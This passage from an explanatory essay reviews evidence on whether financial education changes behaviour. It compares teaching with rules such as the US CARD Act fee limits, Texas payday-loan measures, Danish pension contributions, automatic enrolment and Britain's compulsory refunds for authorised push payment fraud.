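Kaiser and colleagues estimate that real differences between programmes account for at least 86 percent of the variation between studies, and chance for the rest. A meta-analysis that allows for these differences describes the average programme better, but it also gives more weight to small studies, so its result is more sensitive to whether journals publish them selectively.

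Small studies are a problem here because the effects are small. An experiment needs about 3,100 participants, half in each group, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD. The median experiment in Kaiser and colleagues' collection had 840. Many experiments of that size will miss a real effect, which is one reason early results looked so discouraging. Those that detect one will tend to overestimate it, because in a small sample only a large estimate is statistically significant. If journals prefer significant results, the published average will be too high.

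In the journal version of their paper, Kaiser and colleagues (2022) concluded that statistically insignificant results were less likely to be published. Correcting for this lowered the estimated effect of financial education on behaviour from 0.10 to 0.057 standard deviations (SD) and on knowledge from 0.20 to 0.15 SD. Both estimates remained clearly above zero. In the seven experiments large enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.1 SD, the average effect was about 0.04 SD.

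Mistakes in the earlier paper also played a part. Kaiser and colleagues could not reproduce the figure of 0.018 exactly, and they found four errors in how the first team had recorded or classified experiments. In one, the team recorded an Indian trial as finding a negative effect on saving, but the trial had measured purchases of rainfall insurance and found a positive but uncertain effect.

The corrected estimate of 0.057 SD is close to the 0.064 SD that Fernandes and colleagues got from all their teaching studies. The agreement is partly luck, because 75 of their 90 estimates came from weaker designs, such as comparing the same people before and after a course, which usually overstate a programme's effect. Still, the average course probably changes the behaviour of two to four people in a hundred, a narrower range than the dispute between the two camps implies.

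### Time, income and debt

Fernandes and colleagues found that the effects of financial education faded quickly. Their model predicted that 18 hours of instruction had the same effect after ten months as 6 hours had immediately afterwards. Beyond about a year and a half, even 24 hours had no detectable effect on behaviour.

That model rested on 29 observations. Kaiser and colleagues ran a similar one on 419 estimates from 52 experiments and found no clear pattern. They also grouped the experiments by how long the researchers had waited before measuring behaviour. The average effect was 0.099 SD within six months, 0.071 SD after six months or more, and 0.057 SD after two years or more. Only seven experiments had waited two years, and the uncertainty around their average ran from almost zero to 0.11 SD. Some of the benefit appears to fade in the first half-year, but these experiments cannot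 show what happens over ten years, the period that matters for a pension.

Fernandes and colleagues recommend "just in time" education, which teaches people about a decision shortly before they make it, partly because the effects of financial education fade. David McKenzie, an economist who has worked on several trials, reached a similar view in the World Bank's *Do financial literacy interventions actually work better than I think they do*. The only one of his programmes that clearly succeeded trained Indonesian migrants together with their families, just before the migrants left for jobs that paid far more than they had ever earned. Knowledge, behaviour and savings all improved. In Mexico City, researchers sent 40,000 letters inviting people to a general course and received 42 replies.

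The two meta-analyses also disagree about people on low incomes. In Fernandes and colleagues' data, teaching had a weaker effect on them, about 0.05 SD against 0.07 SD for the general population. Kaiser and Menkhoff's earlier *Does Financial Education Impact Financial Literacy and Financial Behavior* (2017) also found smaller effects for low-income participants. In the 76 experiments that Kaiser and colleagues later analyzed, the gap almost vanished, at 0.099 SD for people on low incomes and 0.104 SD for others. Nearly three quarters of the estimates in that collection concern people with below-average incomes, so it is now hard to argue that teaching works only for better-off people. An equal effect in standard deviations can still be worth less to a household with little money, and Kaiser and colleagues note that people with too few resources may be unable to act on what they learn.

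Some programmes try to solve that problem by combining lessons with something people can use, such as a bank account or a savings scheme that matches their deposits. In *Interventions designed to improve financial capability*, Birkenmaier, Maynard and Kim (2022) reviewed 24 studies of these combinations in rich countries. All the studies were American and 17 were randomised, but they measured such different outcomes that the reviewers could not calculate an average. They concluded that strong evidence of effectiveness was lacking. Some of the combinations may still work well.

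The case for financial education is weakest for debt. Kaiser and colleagues estimate that education improves saving by about 0.10 SD and budgeting by about 0.15 SD. For credit behaviour, such as repaying on time and avoiding expensive loans, they estimate an effect of about 0.04 SD, which they could not distinguish from zero. That effect disappears in the models that give most weight to the largest studies. Fernandes and colleagues did not find debt harder to change than other behaviours, but most of their studies were not randomised. The experiments do not explain why education would affect borrowing less than saving. One plausible reason is that a person can start saving $10 a week on their own, whereas the cost of a loan depends on the lender's terms and on whether the borrower's income holds up. Much of what Willis criticises, from adjustable mortgages to overdraft fees, involves borrowing.

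### Confidence without skill

Randomised experiments have also tested Willis's suspicion that courses make some people more confident without making them more skilled.

Brugiavini, Cavapozzi and colleagues (2015), in *Financial education, literacy and investment attitudes*, randomly assigned students at a university in north-eastern Italy to watch a video lesson of about 20 minutes, either on compound interest, inflation and spreading investments or on the history of the Venetian lagoon. The students answered questions before and after the lesson, and rated their own financial knowledge from 1 to 7. 579 students took part online and 100 in a laboratory.

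Students learned from the finance lesson. In the online group, the share who answered the compound interest question correctly rose by 31 percent among those who watched it and fell by 1 percent among those who watched the history lesson. But the students' ratings of their own knowledge rose more than their scores, and many who rated themselves higher had not improved. Students took the test immediately after the video, and the investment questions were hypothetical, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra confidence led anyone into a bad decision.

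*Financial education and confidence in financial knowledge* (Atlas, Porto and colleagues, 2019) reports an American experiment that followed young adults for six months after a longer course. Participants' confidence outlasted both their tested knowledge and their good intentions, so a graduate of such a course may feel informed about interest rates after forgetting how they work. Yet confidence may also help people act, since someone who feels incapable may never open a pension form. In the experiment, confidence went with better intentions and better day-to-day management of money. In the surveys by Fernandes and colleagues, people who felt able to find and judge financial information also tended to have better credit and pay fewer fees.

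The harm from added confidence probably depends on the decision. Confidence helps when the usual mistake is to do nothing, such as not joining a workplace pension or not disputing a charge, but it is dangerous when the usual mistake is to act, such as buying an investment that a more hesitant person would have refused. Willis cited research showing that individual investors who trade frequently earn lower returns. Her suspicion has partly held up, because short courses can raise confidence more than skill. But neither experiment supports her further claim that the people who gained confidence went on to make worse decisions.

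### Numeracy and mortgage default

Some of the best evidence that competence does matter comes from the American housing crisis. *Numerical ability predicts mortgage default* (Gerardi, Goette and Meier, 2013) surveyed people who had taken out subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) in 2006 and 2007. It measured their ability to do simple calculations and matched their answers to detailed records of each loan and its payments. This avoids the weakness Willis had complained of, because borrowers did not have to report their own missed payments.

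An earlier version, *Financial Literacy and Subprime Mortgage Delinquency* (2010), reports that lenders began foreclosure about two thirds less often in the group with the highest numerical ability than in the group with the lowest. The link remained after the researchers controlled for a broad set of social and economic characteristics and for other mental abilities.

The researchers looked for evidence that borrowers with poor numeracy defaulted because they had signed worse contracts, and found none. These borrowers seem to have defaulted because of what they did after signing, whatever kind of mortgage they had. The study does not identify that behaviour, though some households may have misjudged how far a month's pay would stretch. Defenders of education can reasonably say that better rules about mortgage contracts would not have removed the gap in default rates between borrowers with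 poor and good numeracy.

The study is weaker evidence about what a course would do. The researchers compared people who already differed in numeracy, which builds up over years of schooling, and seven hours of financial education cannot make a weak mathematician into a strong one. The people compared may also have differed in ways that nobody measured, as happened with the knowledge tests. And because every borrower in the survey had a subprime loan made at the height of the lending boom, the study can show which of them were most likely to default, but not how many would have defaulted if lenders had checked their incomes.

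### Compulsory courses in American schools

The experiments mostly test short courses over short periods. Some American states allow a longer test because they require pupils to study personal finance before they finish high school. States introduced the requirement in different years, so researchers can compare pupils who graduated just before it with those who graduated just after, then subtract the change over the same years in states without it. For example, if the average credit score of young adults rises by 12 points in a state that adopts the requirement and by 7 points in states that do not, the estimated effect is 5 points.

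Kaiser and colleagues review these studies, which found more encouraging results on debt than the experiments did. After the requirements took effect, young adults had higher credit scores, less debt other than student loans and fewer defaults. They made less use of payday loans, which are small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. Students moved from high-interest to low-interest borrowing and repaid more of what they owed. People who did not go beyond high school were more likely to have a bank account.

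These results deserve some weight because they cover real policies and behaviour several years after the lessons, but the design is weaker than a randomised experiment. A state that starts to require personal finance may also change its mathematics teaching or lending laws in the same years, and the subtraction does not remove the effects of changes that happen only in that state.

Bernheim, Garrett and Maki reported in 2001 that state rules requiring financial education in schools, introduced between 1957 and 1982, had improved people's investing. Cole, Paulson and Shastry re-examined the same rules in 2016, allowing for lasting differences between states, and found no effect on investing or credit management. States with the rules had apparently differed from the others all along. The rules also often required little of schools, sometimes only one lecture by a visiting banker.

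A randomised trial in Peru suggests that schools can provide financial education cheaply. A year of lessons cost $4.80 a pupil and raised scores on an international test of financial literacy without lowering results in other subjects. The teachers' own financial knowledge and credit scores also improved. Teaching in state schools avoids the problem McKenzie met in Mexico City, where almost nobody came, because the state already employs the teachers and the pupils are already in class.

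### Whether the effect is too small

*Is financial knowledge enough* (Lorenz, Mauser and Zieser, 2025), a more recent review, reached a similar conclusion. It covered 68 studies from OECD countries for Austria's central bank and found that education often improves knowledge, but that its effects on attitudes and behaviour are mixed. New methods of teaching may do better. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, used purpose-built chatbots to correct financial misconceptions, and in three experiments the corrections lasted. Explanations pitched below a participant's level seemed less credible and worked much less well, and a teacher with thirty pupils can rarely avoid pitching too low for some of them. But the experiments again measured what people believed, and the older research gives good reason to expect a smaller change in what they do.

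The best argument for financial education is its low cost. Only 20 of the papers that Kaiser and colleagues collected discussed costs, with a mean of $60.40 per participant and a median of $22.90. At the mean, teaching 100 people costs about $6,000. If four of them change their behaviour, each change costs about $1,500. If only 2.3 do, as the estimate corrected for publication bias implies, each change costs about $2,600. At the median, the figures are roughly $570 and $1,000. Those amounts would be well spent on getting a young worker into a pension scheme with employer contributions, but not on persuading somebody to keep a budget for a few months.

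Kaiser and colleagues present their own calculation more favourably, as $60.40 for an improvement of a fifth of a standard deviation, but that is the gain in knowledge, and the gain in behaviour is half that or less. McKenzie worked out an example in dollars from a trial in the Philippines, where the average participant had savings of about $142 and an effect of 0.057 SD would have added about $9. Spending $23 to get someone to save $9 more does not look like good value. This calculation is a little harsh, since participants may keep saving more after the trial ends. But it also counts the extra savings as pure gain, when the participant had $9 less to spend on something else. McKenzie began as a sceptic but became slightly more favourable to education after reading the meta-analysis, at least where it is cheap.

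The 76 experiments show that financial education has some effect, though the claim that it has none was a fair reading of 13 early papers. Whether the effect is too small depends on what a government uses education for. It can be worth its cost as one cheap service among others, offered when people are about to make a large decision. As the main protection against bad loans and fees, it falls far short. Even on the more generous estimate, of the 50 people in 100 who would not have acted without a course, about 46 still do not act after an average one. Courses tested in randomised trials have also changed borrowing less than any other behaviour.

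## What happens when products and rules change instead

A course changes the behaviour of two to four people in a hundred, and whether that matters depends on what a government could do instead. Willis wanted better rules, but rules can fail too, because firms may raise another price, stop lending or ignore them. The most useful evidence comes from places that tried information and rules on the same product at about the same time, as the United States did in its 2009 credit card law.

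### Credit card fees and the notice on the statement

From February 2010, the US CARD Act allowed card companies to charge customers for exceeding their credit limit only if they had agreed to such fees in advance. From August 2010, it generally capped late fees at $25, or $35 if one of the previous six payments had also been late. The Act also required monthly statements to show how long it would take and how much it would cost to repay the debt through minimum payments, along with the monthly payment that would clear it in 36 months.

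In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015) studied monthly records of 160 million accounts at eight large banks. Before the Act, customers with credit scores below 620, which signal a high risk of default, paid 20.6 percent of their average balance each year in interest and another 23.3 percent in fees. Customers with scores of 800 or more paid 2.9 percent in fees.

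The researchers compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which the Act did not cover, to separate the Act's effects from those of the recovery from the financial crisis. The same banks issued both kinds of card, and for both they checked the applicant's personal credit score and held the cardholder personally liable. Fees on the two had moved together before the Act. In February 2010, over-limit fees on consumer cards fell almost to zero, while those on small-business cards followed their earlier path. The table shows the changes on consumer cards minus those on small-business cards.

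| | Credit score below 660 | Credit score 660 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Over-limit fees, as a share of the balance | down 3.3 points | down 0.3 points |
| Late fees | down 1.5 points | down 0.3 points |
| All fees | down 5.3 points | down 0.5 points |
| Saving per account per year | $57.69 | $7.59 |

Across all customers, fees fell by 1.6 percent of balances. Americans owed $744 billion on their cards in early 2010, so the researchers put the total saving at $11.9 billion a year.

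Borrowers did not have to learn anything to get this money. They paid late about as often as before, and banks mostly kept approving purchases over the limit but stopped charging fees for them. The over-limit rule is close to the one Willis wanted for overdrafts after her brother's $35 fee.

The banking industry had warned that companies would recover the lost fees elsewhere. They would have to if competition had already pushed the total price of a card down to its cost, because otherwise they would lose money. They would also recover the fees if customers watched fees as closely as the interest rate, because then only the total price would affect demand. A fee limit saves customers money only if banks earn more than their costs and customers overlook some of the fees.

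Both conditions seem to have held. Interest charges on consumer cards did not rise relative to those on small-business cards, even for new customers, and neither did other fees. The best estimate is that banks recovered none of the lost revenue through interest, though the recovery could have been as high as 61 percent. In that case, a customer with a low score would have paid back about $35 of the $57.69 and kept about $22.50. The researchers had less than two years of data after the limits took effect, so they could not see whether banks later invented new fees.

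The notice on the statement did much less. A hypothetical customer who owed $1,000 at 16.5 percent interest, the average rate before the Act, would clear the debt in about seven years by paying $20 a month, for a total of $1,660. At $35 a month, she would finish in three years and pay about $1,260. The notice showed people this kind of comparison every month, with their own figures. The share of accounts paying at roughly the 36-month rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3 percent. Among accounts with balances above $1,000, it rose by about 0.8 points.

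Agarwal and colleagues could not tell whether those customers had previously been paying less or more. To find the largest possible benefit, they assumed that all of them had been paying nothing. Each customer would then save $24 a year in interest, for a national total of $57 million, about 0.5% of the saving from the fee limits. A better notice might have done more, since many people who bank online never open the statement it appears on.

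### A warning and a limit on payday loans

A warning worked better in Texas, where the product was simpler. A typical payday loan costs about $15 for every $100 borrowed for two weeks. From January 2012, Texas made lenders hand customers a one-page disclosure before each loan. The page showed how much renewing the loan for up to three months would cost in dollars, how its annual rate compared with those of other kinds of credit, and that four in ten borrowers renew five or more times. The legislature took the idea from an experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse, in which a message about accumulated fees reduced borrowing by 11 percent.

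Austin and Dallas went further, with ordinances that limited a loan to 20 percent of the borrower's gross monthly income and required the borrower to repay a quarter of the original loan at each renewal. Someone who borrows $400 at the typical price, renews five times and repays none of the loan until the end pays $360 in fees. Under the city rule, she would owe $300 after the first renewal, $200 after the second and $100 after the third, and would pay $150 in fees.

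Wang and Burke (2021), in *The Effects of Disclosure and Enforcement on Payday Lending in Texas*, compared lending in Texas with lending in other states. The information page reduced loan volume by 13 percent, and the effect lasted at least the six months they studied. The city limits reduced it by 61 percent in Austin and 44 percent in Dallas. Lenders did not raise prices in response to either measure.

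The ordinances became law on 1 January 2012, but lenders carried on as before until the cities began enforcing them, Austin in May and Dallas in June. A government that replaces teaching with a rule also has to pay inspectors to enforce it.

A 13 percent reduction is a good result for a sheet of paper, and it supports the case for teaching people just before they decide. The reductions in Austin and Dallas are harder to judge. Customers in the credit card study kept money they would otherwise have paid in fees, but a person who does not get a payday loan may have avoided months of renewals or missed the rent, and the volume of lending does not show which.

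### Saving without deciding to

Governments have long tried to raise retirement saving with tax breaks, but like courses, these work only if people respond. Employers and governments can instead pay part of a worker's earnings straight into a pension. *Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowdout in Retirement Savings Accounts* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2012) compares the two approaches using tax records for the whole Danish population from 1995 to 2009.

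A worker whose employer starts to pay more into her pension can cancel the increase by paying in less herself or by saving less at the bank. Researchers tested whether people do this by following workers who changed jobs. For one group, who had all been making their own contributions, the new employer paid in an average of 5.64 percent of pay more than the old one. These workers cut their own contributions by only 0.56 percent of pay, so about nine tenths of the increase remained.

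Total saving, including bank savings, rose by about 80 øre for every extra krone (100 øre) from the employer across all the job changes. The difference lasted for at least ten years. The result was the same for people who had moved because of mass layoffs at their old firm, which suggests that it wasn't simply due to keen savers seeking out generous employers.

In 1999, Denmark reduced the tax break on one type of pension account by 14 øre per krone for people in the top tax bracket. Of those who had been paying into such accounts, 81 percent did not change what they paid. Most of the other 19 percent stopped paying in, but for each krone they no longer put into these accounts, they put 57 øre into another type of pension and nearly all the rest into ordinary savings. By one estimate, each krone the government spends on such tax breaks adds less than 1 øre to total saving, with an upper bound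 of 28 øre.

Chetty and colleagues estimate that about 85 percent of Danes are passive savers, who carry on as before when such changes happen, while the rest are active savers, who adjust. Active savers tended to be older and wealthier and were more likely to have training in economics. They mostly used their knowledge to move money they would have saved anyway to wherever the tax treatment was best, though someone defending financial education could still take their training as a sign that knowledge helps people respond to incentives.

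The extra 80 øre that automatic contributions added to savings came out of what people would otherwise have spent, and a household short of money may need to spend it.

The Danish results may not apply to other countries. *Missed Behaviors*, a commentary from the American benefits institute EBRI, objects that the Danish retirement system differs in several critical ways. It also notes that total saving fell sharply in 2004, when a compulsory Danish savings scheme lapsed, so the scheme raised saving only while it was in force. More recent American evidence supports the main Danish result. In *Improving 401(k) Matches Using Hypothetical Choices*, Carranza, Choukhmane and colleagues (2026) asked workers how much they would save under different pension plans and checked the answers against real account records. Workers' contributions barely responded to the employer's match rate, and money that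 employers contributed regardless of whether workers saved did not displace workers' own saving.

### Why automatic enrolment does less than early studies suggested

Many American employers use a milder measure, automatic enrolment, which puts new staff into the 401(k) plan unless they opt out. Some plans also raise each worker's contribution every year unless the worker objects. Early studies found that automatic enrolment greatly increased the share of workers who contributed. A 2022 law requires most new 401(k) plans to include both automatic enrolment and yearly increases.

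Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) tested in *Smaller than We Thought?* how much of this money is still there years later. They took nine firms that had introduced one or both features between 2005 and 2011, and compared 62,430 people who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. When they projected forward from the first year, much as the early studies had done, saving rose by an average of 2.6 percent of income. When they followed people for five years and counted the money that left the accounts, the increase was 0.6 percent. For someone who earns $40,000, that is $240 a year instead of $1,040.

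Part of the gap closed because workers who had to sign up themselves eventually did so and then raised their contributions. Workers also refused the automatic increases far more often than expected. In a larger group of 21 firms, 43 percent accepted the first increase and 29 percent the third. An earlier study had reported that about 85 percent accepted.

Job changes caused the remaining losses. Many workers left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and on average workers took 42 percent of their balance in cash when they left. A worker who saved 3 percent of a $40,000 salary and quit after eight months would have $800 in the account. Employers could close any account under $1,000 and post the worker a cheque, and almost all balances that small left the retirement system as cash.

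*The Edlin factor strikes again* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, repeats a description of the finding as a 76 percent cut to the "crown jewel of the Nudge literature". The original research did not fail to replicate, although that description makes it sound as if it did. Automatic enrolment raised saving a good deal in the first year at most of the firms. The estimate fell because the researchers, some of whom had written the early studies, tracked the savings for longer. Few trials of financial education have lasted even two years, so its long-run effect could also be smaller than reported.

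Nine firms are a small sample, and the average effect remained positive. Choi and colleagues suggest that compulsory saving, or limits on withdrawals before retirement, may do more. Automatic enrolment also leaves the investment risk with the worker, as any 401(k) does.

### What price caps can cost

A cap on loan charges can leave some people unable to borrow. Suppose a payday lender spends $40 to make a two-week loan of $400, including losses on unpaid loans, and charges $60. A cap of $45 would reduce the lender's profit, but the customer would still get the loan. A cap of 36 percent a year would allow a charge of about $5.50, and the lender would stop making such loans.

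Credit card companies had room to absorb a cap. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that, even in the crisis years before the CARD Act's limits, card lending earned a return on equity above 10 percent, more than five times the average for the financial sector. They found no sign that the Act reduced lending to people with low credit scores. But their estimates don't rule out a fall of up to 26 percent in those customers' credit limits, and the figures for new accounts varied too much to be conclusive. The Act's limits also took effect while defaults were falling and card profits were rising. A similar cap in a worse year might have affected lending more.

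Other research is less favourable to caps and bans. Wang and Burke cite two studies in which binding price ceilings left customers no better off, because their costs rose elsewhere. Two more found that people overdrew their accounts or bounced cheques more often after a ban on payday loans, and another found that borrowers turned to other expensive credit. By contrast, Desai and Elliehausen found little change in how well people kept up with their other debts after such bans. Researchers also disagree about whether payday loans help or harm borrowers, which makes it hard to say how much a ban hurts them.

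Banks may also recover only part of the revenue they lose to a fee cap. When the United States limited the fees that banks collect from shops on debit card payments, banks made up about 30 percent of the lost revenue, according to a Federal Reserve study that Agarwal and colleagues cite.

### Two of the three claims

These results strengthen the claim that education does too little, at least for fees. The fee limits saved borrowers about two hundred times as much as the notice could have, in the same market and under the same law. A good course might do better than a notice of a few lines on a bill, though. The case against education is weaker in retirement saving, because automatic enrolment, the usual American alternative, also has modest effects.

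The studies do not show that education draws attention away from causes that institutions control. They measured fees, loans and savings, not what voters and lawmakers do once they can point to a teaching or information programme. Congress put the notice and the fee limits into a single act, which passed the Senate 90 to 5, so in that case information did not replace rules.

The history in Texas can support either view. Wendy Davis, a state senator and an opponent of the payday industry, refused to vote on the disclosure bill and said afterwards that the legislature had done nothing for the people such lenders harm. In her view, a mild measure had replaced a strong one. But Austin and Dallas passed their limits that same summer because local officials thought the state's approach too lenient, so the information page did not satisfy everyone. Nobody knows whether the legislature would have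 limited the loans without a disclosure bill to pass.

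## Who pays when a customer is tricked into sending money

When a customer is tricked into sending money, the fraudster has usually disappeared with it, so somebody else must bear the loss under the law. A law that makes a bank bear it moves the loss from an individual to an institution, the reverse of what happened with pensions.

### Authorised and unauthorised payments

In most rich countries, who bears the loss has depended on who gave the payment instruction. If a thief breaks into an account and moves the money, the payment is unauthorised and the bank usually has to refund it. If somebody tricks the customer into sending the money herself, this is authorised push payment (APP) fraud. "Push" means that the payer sends the money, whereas a shop taking a card payment pulls it from the payer's account. Victims of APP fraud have traditionally borne the loss, since the bank did what its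 customer asked.

An American customer who promptly reports that somebody has stolen access to her account can lose no more than $50, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's page *Banks’ responsibility for scams*. This limit doesn't apply to Ruth, the retired school secretary who sent $9,400 after hearing a clone of her daughter's voice, because she made the payment herself in her banking app.

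### The party that can prevent the loss most cheaply

Under one standard theory of liability, a loss should fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that could prevent it most cheaply, regardless of who instructed the payment. Suppose a fraudster is about to take £1,000 from a victim through an account at another bank, and that bank could stop the fraud by spending £300 on a control such as closer checks on new accounts. Spending £300 to prevent a £1,000 loss is worthwhile overall, but the bank has no financial reason to do it if it bears none of the loss. If it bears half, it spends £300 to save itself £500.

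When two banks split the loss equally, each may spend too little on preventing fraud. A control that costs £600 and prevents £1,000 of harm is worth having, but a bank that bears half the loss will not buy it, because it would save only £500. Making the receiving bank bear the whole loss would solve that problem, but the victim's own bank would then have no financial reason to question the payment before sending it.

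The theory can also favour leaving losses with customers when they are better placed than the bank to prevent them. Somebody buying trainers from a stranger on a marketplace site can ask to see them first, while the bank sees only a small, ordinary transfer. In Ruth's case the receiving bank was better placed, because it knew that the account was nine days old and she had no way to find that out. One free phone call would have prevented her loss, but she could not know in advance which payment was the fraud, so she would have had to call before every urgent payment.

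### Britain's compulsory refunds

British consumers lost £460 million to authorised push payment (APP) fraud in 2023. Since May 2019 many banks had followed a voluntary code to refund victims, with exceptions for customers who had given too little attention to warnings. By 2022 the code covered about 90 percent of the relevant transactions. In 2023 its members refunded 68 percent of the money their customers lost, while firms outside it refunded 17 percent. These figures come from the *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) by Frontier Economics, a consultancy that the Payment Systems Regulator hired to assess the regulator's own policy.

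On 7 October 2024 the regulator made refunds compulsory for all payment firms, meaning banks and other companies that hold accounts and send or receive payments for customers. The rule covers Faster Payments, the British system for near-instant transfers, and the Bank of England adopted a similar one for CHAPS, which carries very large payments. The victim's own firm must normally refund her within five business days, and the firm that received the money then reimburses it for half. Firms need not refund more than £85,000 per claim and may deduct an excess of up to £100.

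A firm can refuse a refund if the customer failed, through gross negligence, to meet a standard of caution. She must consider clear warnings that the payment is probably a scam, report the scam promptly and in any case within 13 months of the last payment, answer reasonable requests for information, and, if asked, report the scam to the police or let her bank do so. A firm cannot apply this standard, or the excess, to a customer whose vulnerability materially affected her ability to protect herself. The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, or ordinary disputes about poor goods and services.

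If Ruth had lived in Britain and lost £9,400, she would probably have got back all of it, or £9,300 if her bank applied the excess. Her bank and the scammer's bank would have shared the cost. Her bank could have pointed to the warning she tapped past, but would have had to show that ignoring it was gross negligence.

### The first year under the rule

Frontier Economics collected data from 23 firms that handle 95 percent of Faster Payments, and interviewed firms, consumer groups and others. It compared April to December 2023 with the year starting in October 2024, leaving out the months between because firms were already preparing for the rule. It dated each scam by when the payment was made and included only scams reported within six months, so that recent scams would not look rarer just because victims had less time to report them.

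Adjusted for the usual summer peak, losses were about 21 percent, or £73 million a year, lower under the rule. Losses per £1 million sent through the system fell from £181 to £116. The number of scam payments fell less, from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month. It rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly because of small frauds.

The study of American card fees could compare consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law left alone. Frontier Economics had no such control group because the rule applied to every firm at once. It looked instead at whether fraud fell most where the rule had changed incentives most. The change was largest for firms that received stolen money, since they had generally refunded nothing before and now owed half of each refund.

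The worst of those firms received 25 to 40 times as much scam money as the best, relative to the payments they handled. The table shows how fraud rates by value changed.

| | Five firms with the highest rates in 2023 | Five firms with the lowest rates in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scam money arriving in the firm's accounts | down 52 to 94 percent | down 23 percent at most; no fall at some firms |
| Scam money that the firm's customers sent | down 43 to 88 percent | from down 36 percent to up 64 percent |

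Interviews support the same explanation. One firm outside the old code said its new exposure led its chief executive to order a review of its fraud controls, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". It built new detection models, began holding risky payments before release, and watched incoming money more closely. Firms that already refunded customers more often said the rule sped up existing plans, especially their work against accounts that criminals use to collect stolen money.

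This pattern fits the £300 example, but it has other possible explanations. Firms with an unusually bad record in one period tend to improve in the next, whatever the rules. Some were also adopting basic controls that their rivals already had. Other policies changed at about the same time. On 30 October 2024 a new law gave firms longer to hold suspicious payments, and that month the regulator extended a service that checks whether the name a customer types matches the name on the account. Frontier Economics thinks that most of the effect of name checks came earlier, because the largest banks had used them since 2020.

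Alternatively, the rule may have prevented more than £73 million in losses if fraud would otherwise have grown, for instance because AI tools make deception easier. Frontier Economics concludes that the rule drove the fall "at least partially" but says it cannot be definite about how much. In its own announcement, the Payment Systems Regulator attributed the falls in losses and in the number of scams to the policy without that qualification.

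#### Investment scams and the banks' higher figure

UK Finance (2026), the trade association for British banks, replied on the day the evaluation came out that APP fraud had risen by 19 percent in 2025. UK Finance and Frontier Economics date losses differently. If a man put £20,000 into a fake bond in June 2024 and learned the truth in December 2025, Frontier Economics would count the loss in June 2024, before the rule existed, and UK Finance would count it when his bank closed the claim. The UK Finance total also includes payments abroad and losses by businesses, which the rule does not generally cover.

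When Frontier Economics regrouped its data by claim date and left out investment scams, its trends broadly agreed with the banks' figures. Investment scams are the main uncertainty. One company that represents victims found that they took 18 months on average to report such a scam, but Frontier Economics collected its data in December 2025, only 14 months after the rule began. Romance scams are also discovered slowly, as victims make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise, according to UK Finance. The 21 percent fall is therefore weak evidence of any change in the frauds that take longest to discover, which tend to involve larger sums.

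#### Publishing the figures

From October 2023, the regulator also published tables showing how much APP fraud each large banking group's customers suffered and how much of it the group refunded. Frontier Economics found no clear sign in account-switching data that customers left the poor performers for safer banks. Firms mostly used the tables to compare themselves with rivals. The consumer group Which? reported that its articles about the rankings drew many readers, so the tables may have put some pressure on firms. However, no firm named them as a main reason for new controls, whereas many named the refund rule.

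### Refunds, costs and fraud outside the rule

Payment firms refunded 54 percent of APP losses by value before the rule and 65 percent afterwards. Of every £100 that scammers took in 2023, victims bore £46 and firms refunded £54. After the rule, scammers took about £79 for every £100 they had taken before. By a rough calculation, victims bore £28 of that and firms refunded £51. The industry's total refunds did not rise, even though firms refunded a larger share of losses, because scammers took less.

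The regulator gives a refund rate of 97 percent, and Frontier Economics cites an earlier figure of 88 percent from the regulator's dashboard. Both rates cover only claims that fall within the rule. The 65 percent figure also counts many losses that firms excluded, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, so it is a better guide to a victim's chances of a refund after any APP scam.

Her chances of a refund also depend on her bank. Refund rates ranged from 21 to 94 percent between firms, partly because firms record claims differently. Former members of the voluntary code refunded 73 percent on average, and other firms 35 percent. Former members applied the excess in 53 percent of cases, and other firms in 93 percent. The share of claims in which firms classed the customer as vulnerable ranged from 2 to 38 percent. Five firms rejected about a fifth of the value of claims as ordinary commercial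 disputes, while others rejected 2 percent or less.

The standard of caution provides some evidence on whether warnings move losses onto the people who receive them. Across the market, firms used it to reject about 3 percent of claims by value. Most of the larger firms used it rarely or never, and one bank that had refused nobody attributed this to the "extremely high threshold" for gross negligence. But one firm outside the old code used it to reject 28 percent of its claims by value. The most common reason for these rejections was that the customer had not supplied information, though large code members relied more on ignored warnings. In Britain, warnings seldom lead to a customer being refused a refund, largely because the law sets the threshold so high. They would matter more if carelessness alone were enough for a refusal.

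The rule cost firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year in fraud prevention, claims handling and reporting. Most could absorb this, but the burden was uneven. The yearly refund bill fell by £14 million at one firm and rose by £18 million at another, and at one firm the increase equalled 2.6 percent of revenue. Some firms told the consultants they worried about very large or complex claims. So far there is no clear evidence that the rule has driven firms out of the market or reduced the use of Faster Payments.

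Criminals also seem to have shifted some activity to payments the rule does not cover. Losses on APP payments to foreign accounts were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the rule, and most of them are included in the figures for overall losses. People in the industry compared fraud to a balloon that bulges elsewhere when squeezed, but the £39 million rise in losses on foreign payments would offset only part of the £73 million fall.

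Frontier Economics combined these amounts into an estimate of the rule's net benefit.

| | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Measured fall in fraud | +73 |
| Extra costs to firms | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit on measured amounts** | **+17 to +29** |
| Assumed fall in scams that victims had not yet reported | +18 |
| Rise in scam payments abroad, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit with both assumptions** | **−4 to +8** |

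The last line of the table depends on two guesses, one that raises the result and one that lowers it. If investment scams did not fall at all, the £18 million disappears and the result is a loss of £10 million to £22 million. If the rule caused only half of the rise in payments abroad, the result improves by nearly £20 million. The table also leaves out any growth in fraud that the rule prevented, the distress that victims avoided and the delays to honest payments. In money alone, the first year was somewhere near break-even if displacement is counted in full. Victims clearly gained, and firms bore most of the cost.

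### Whether refunds make customers careless

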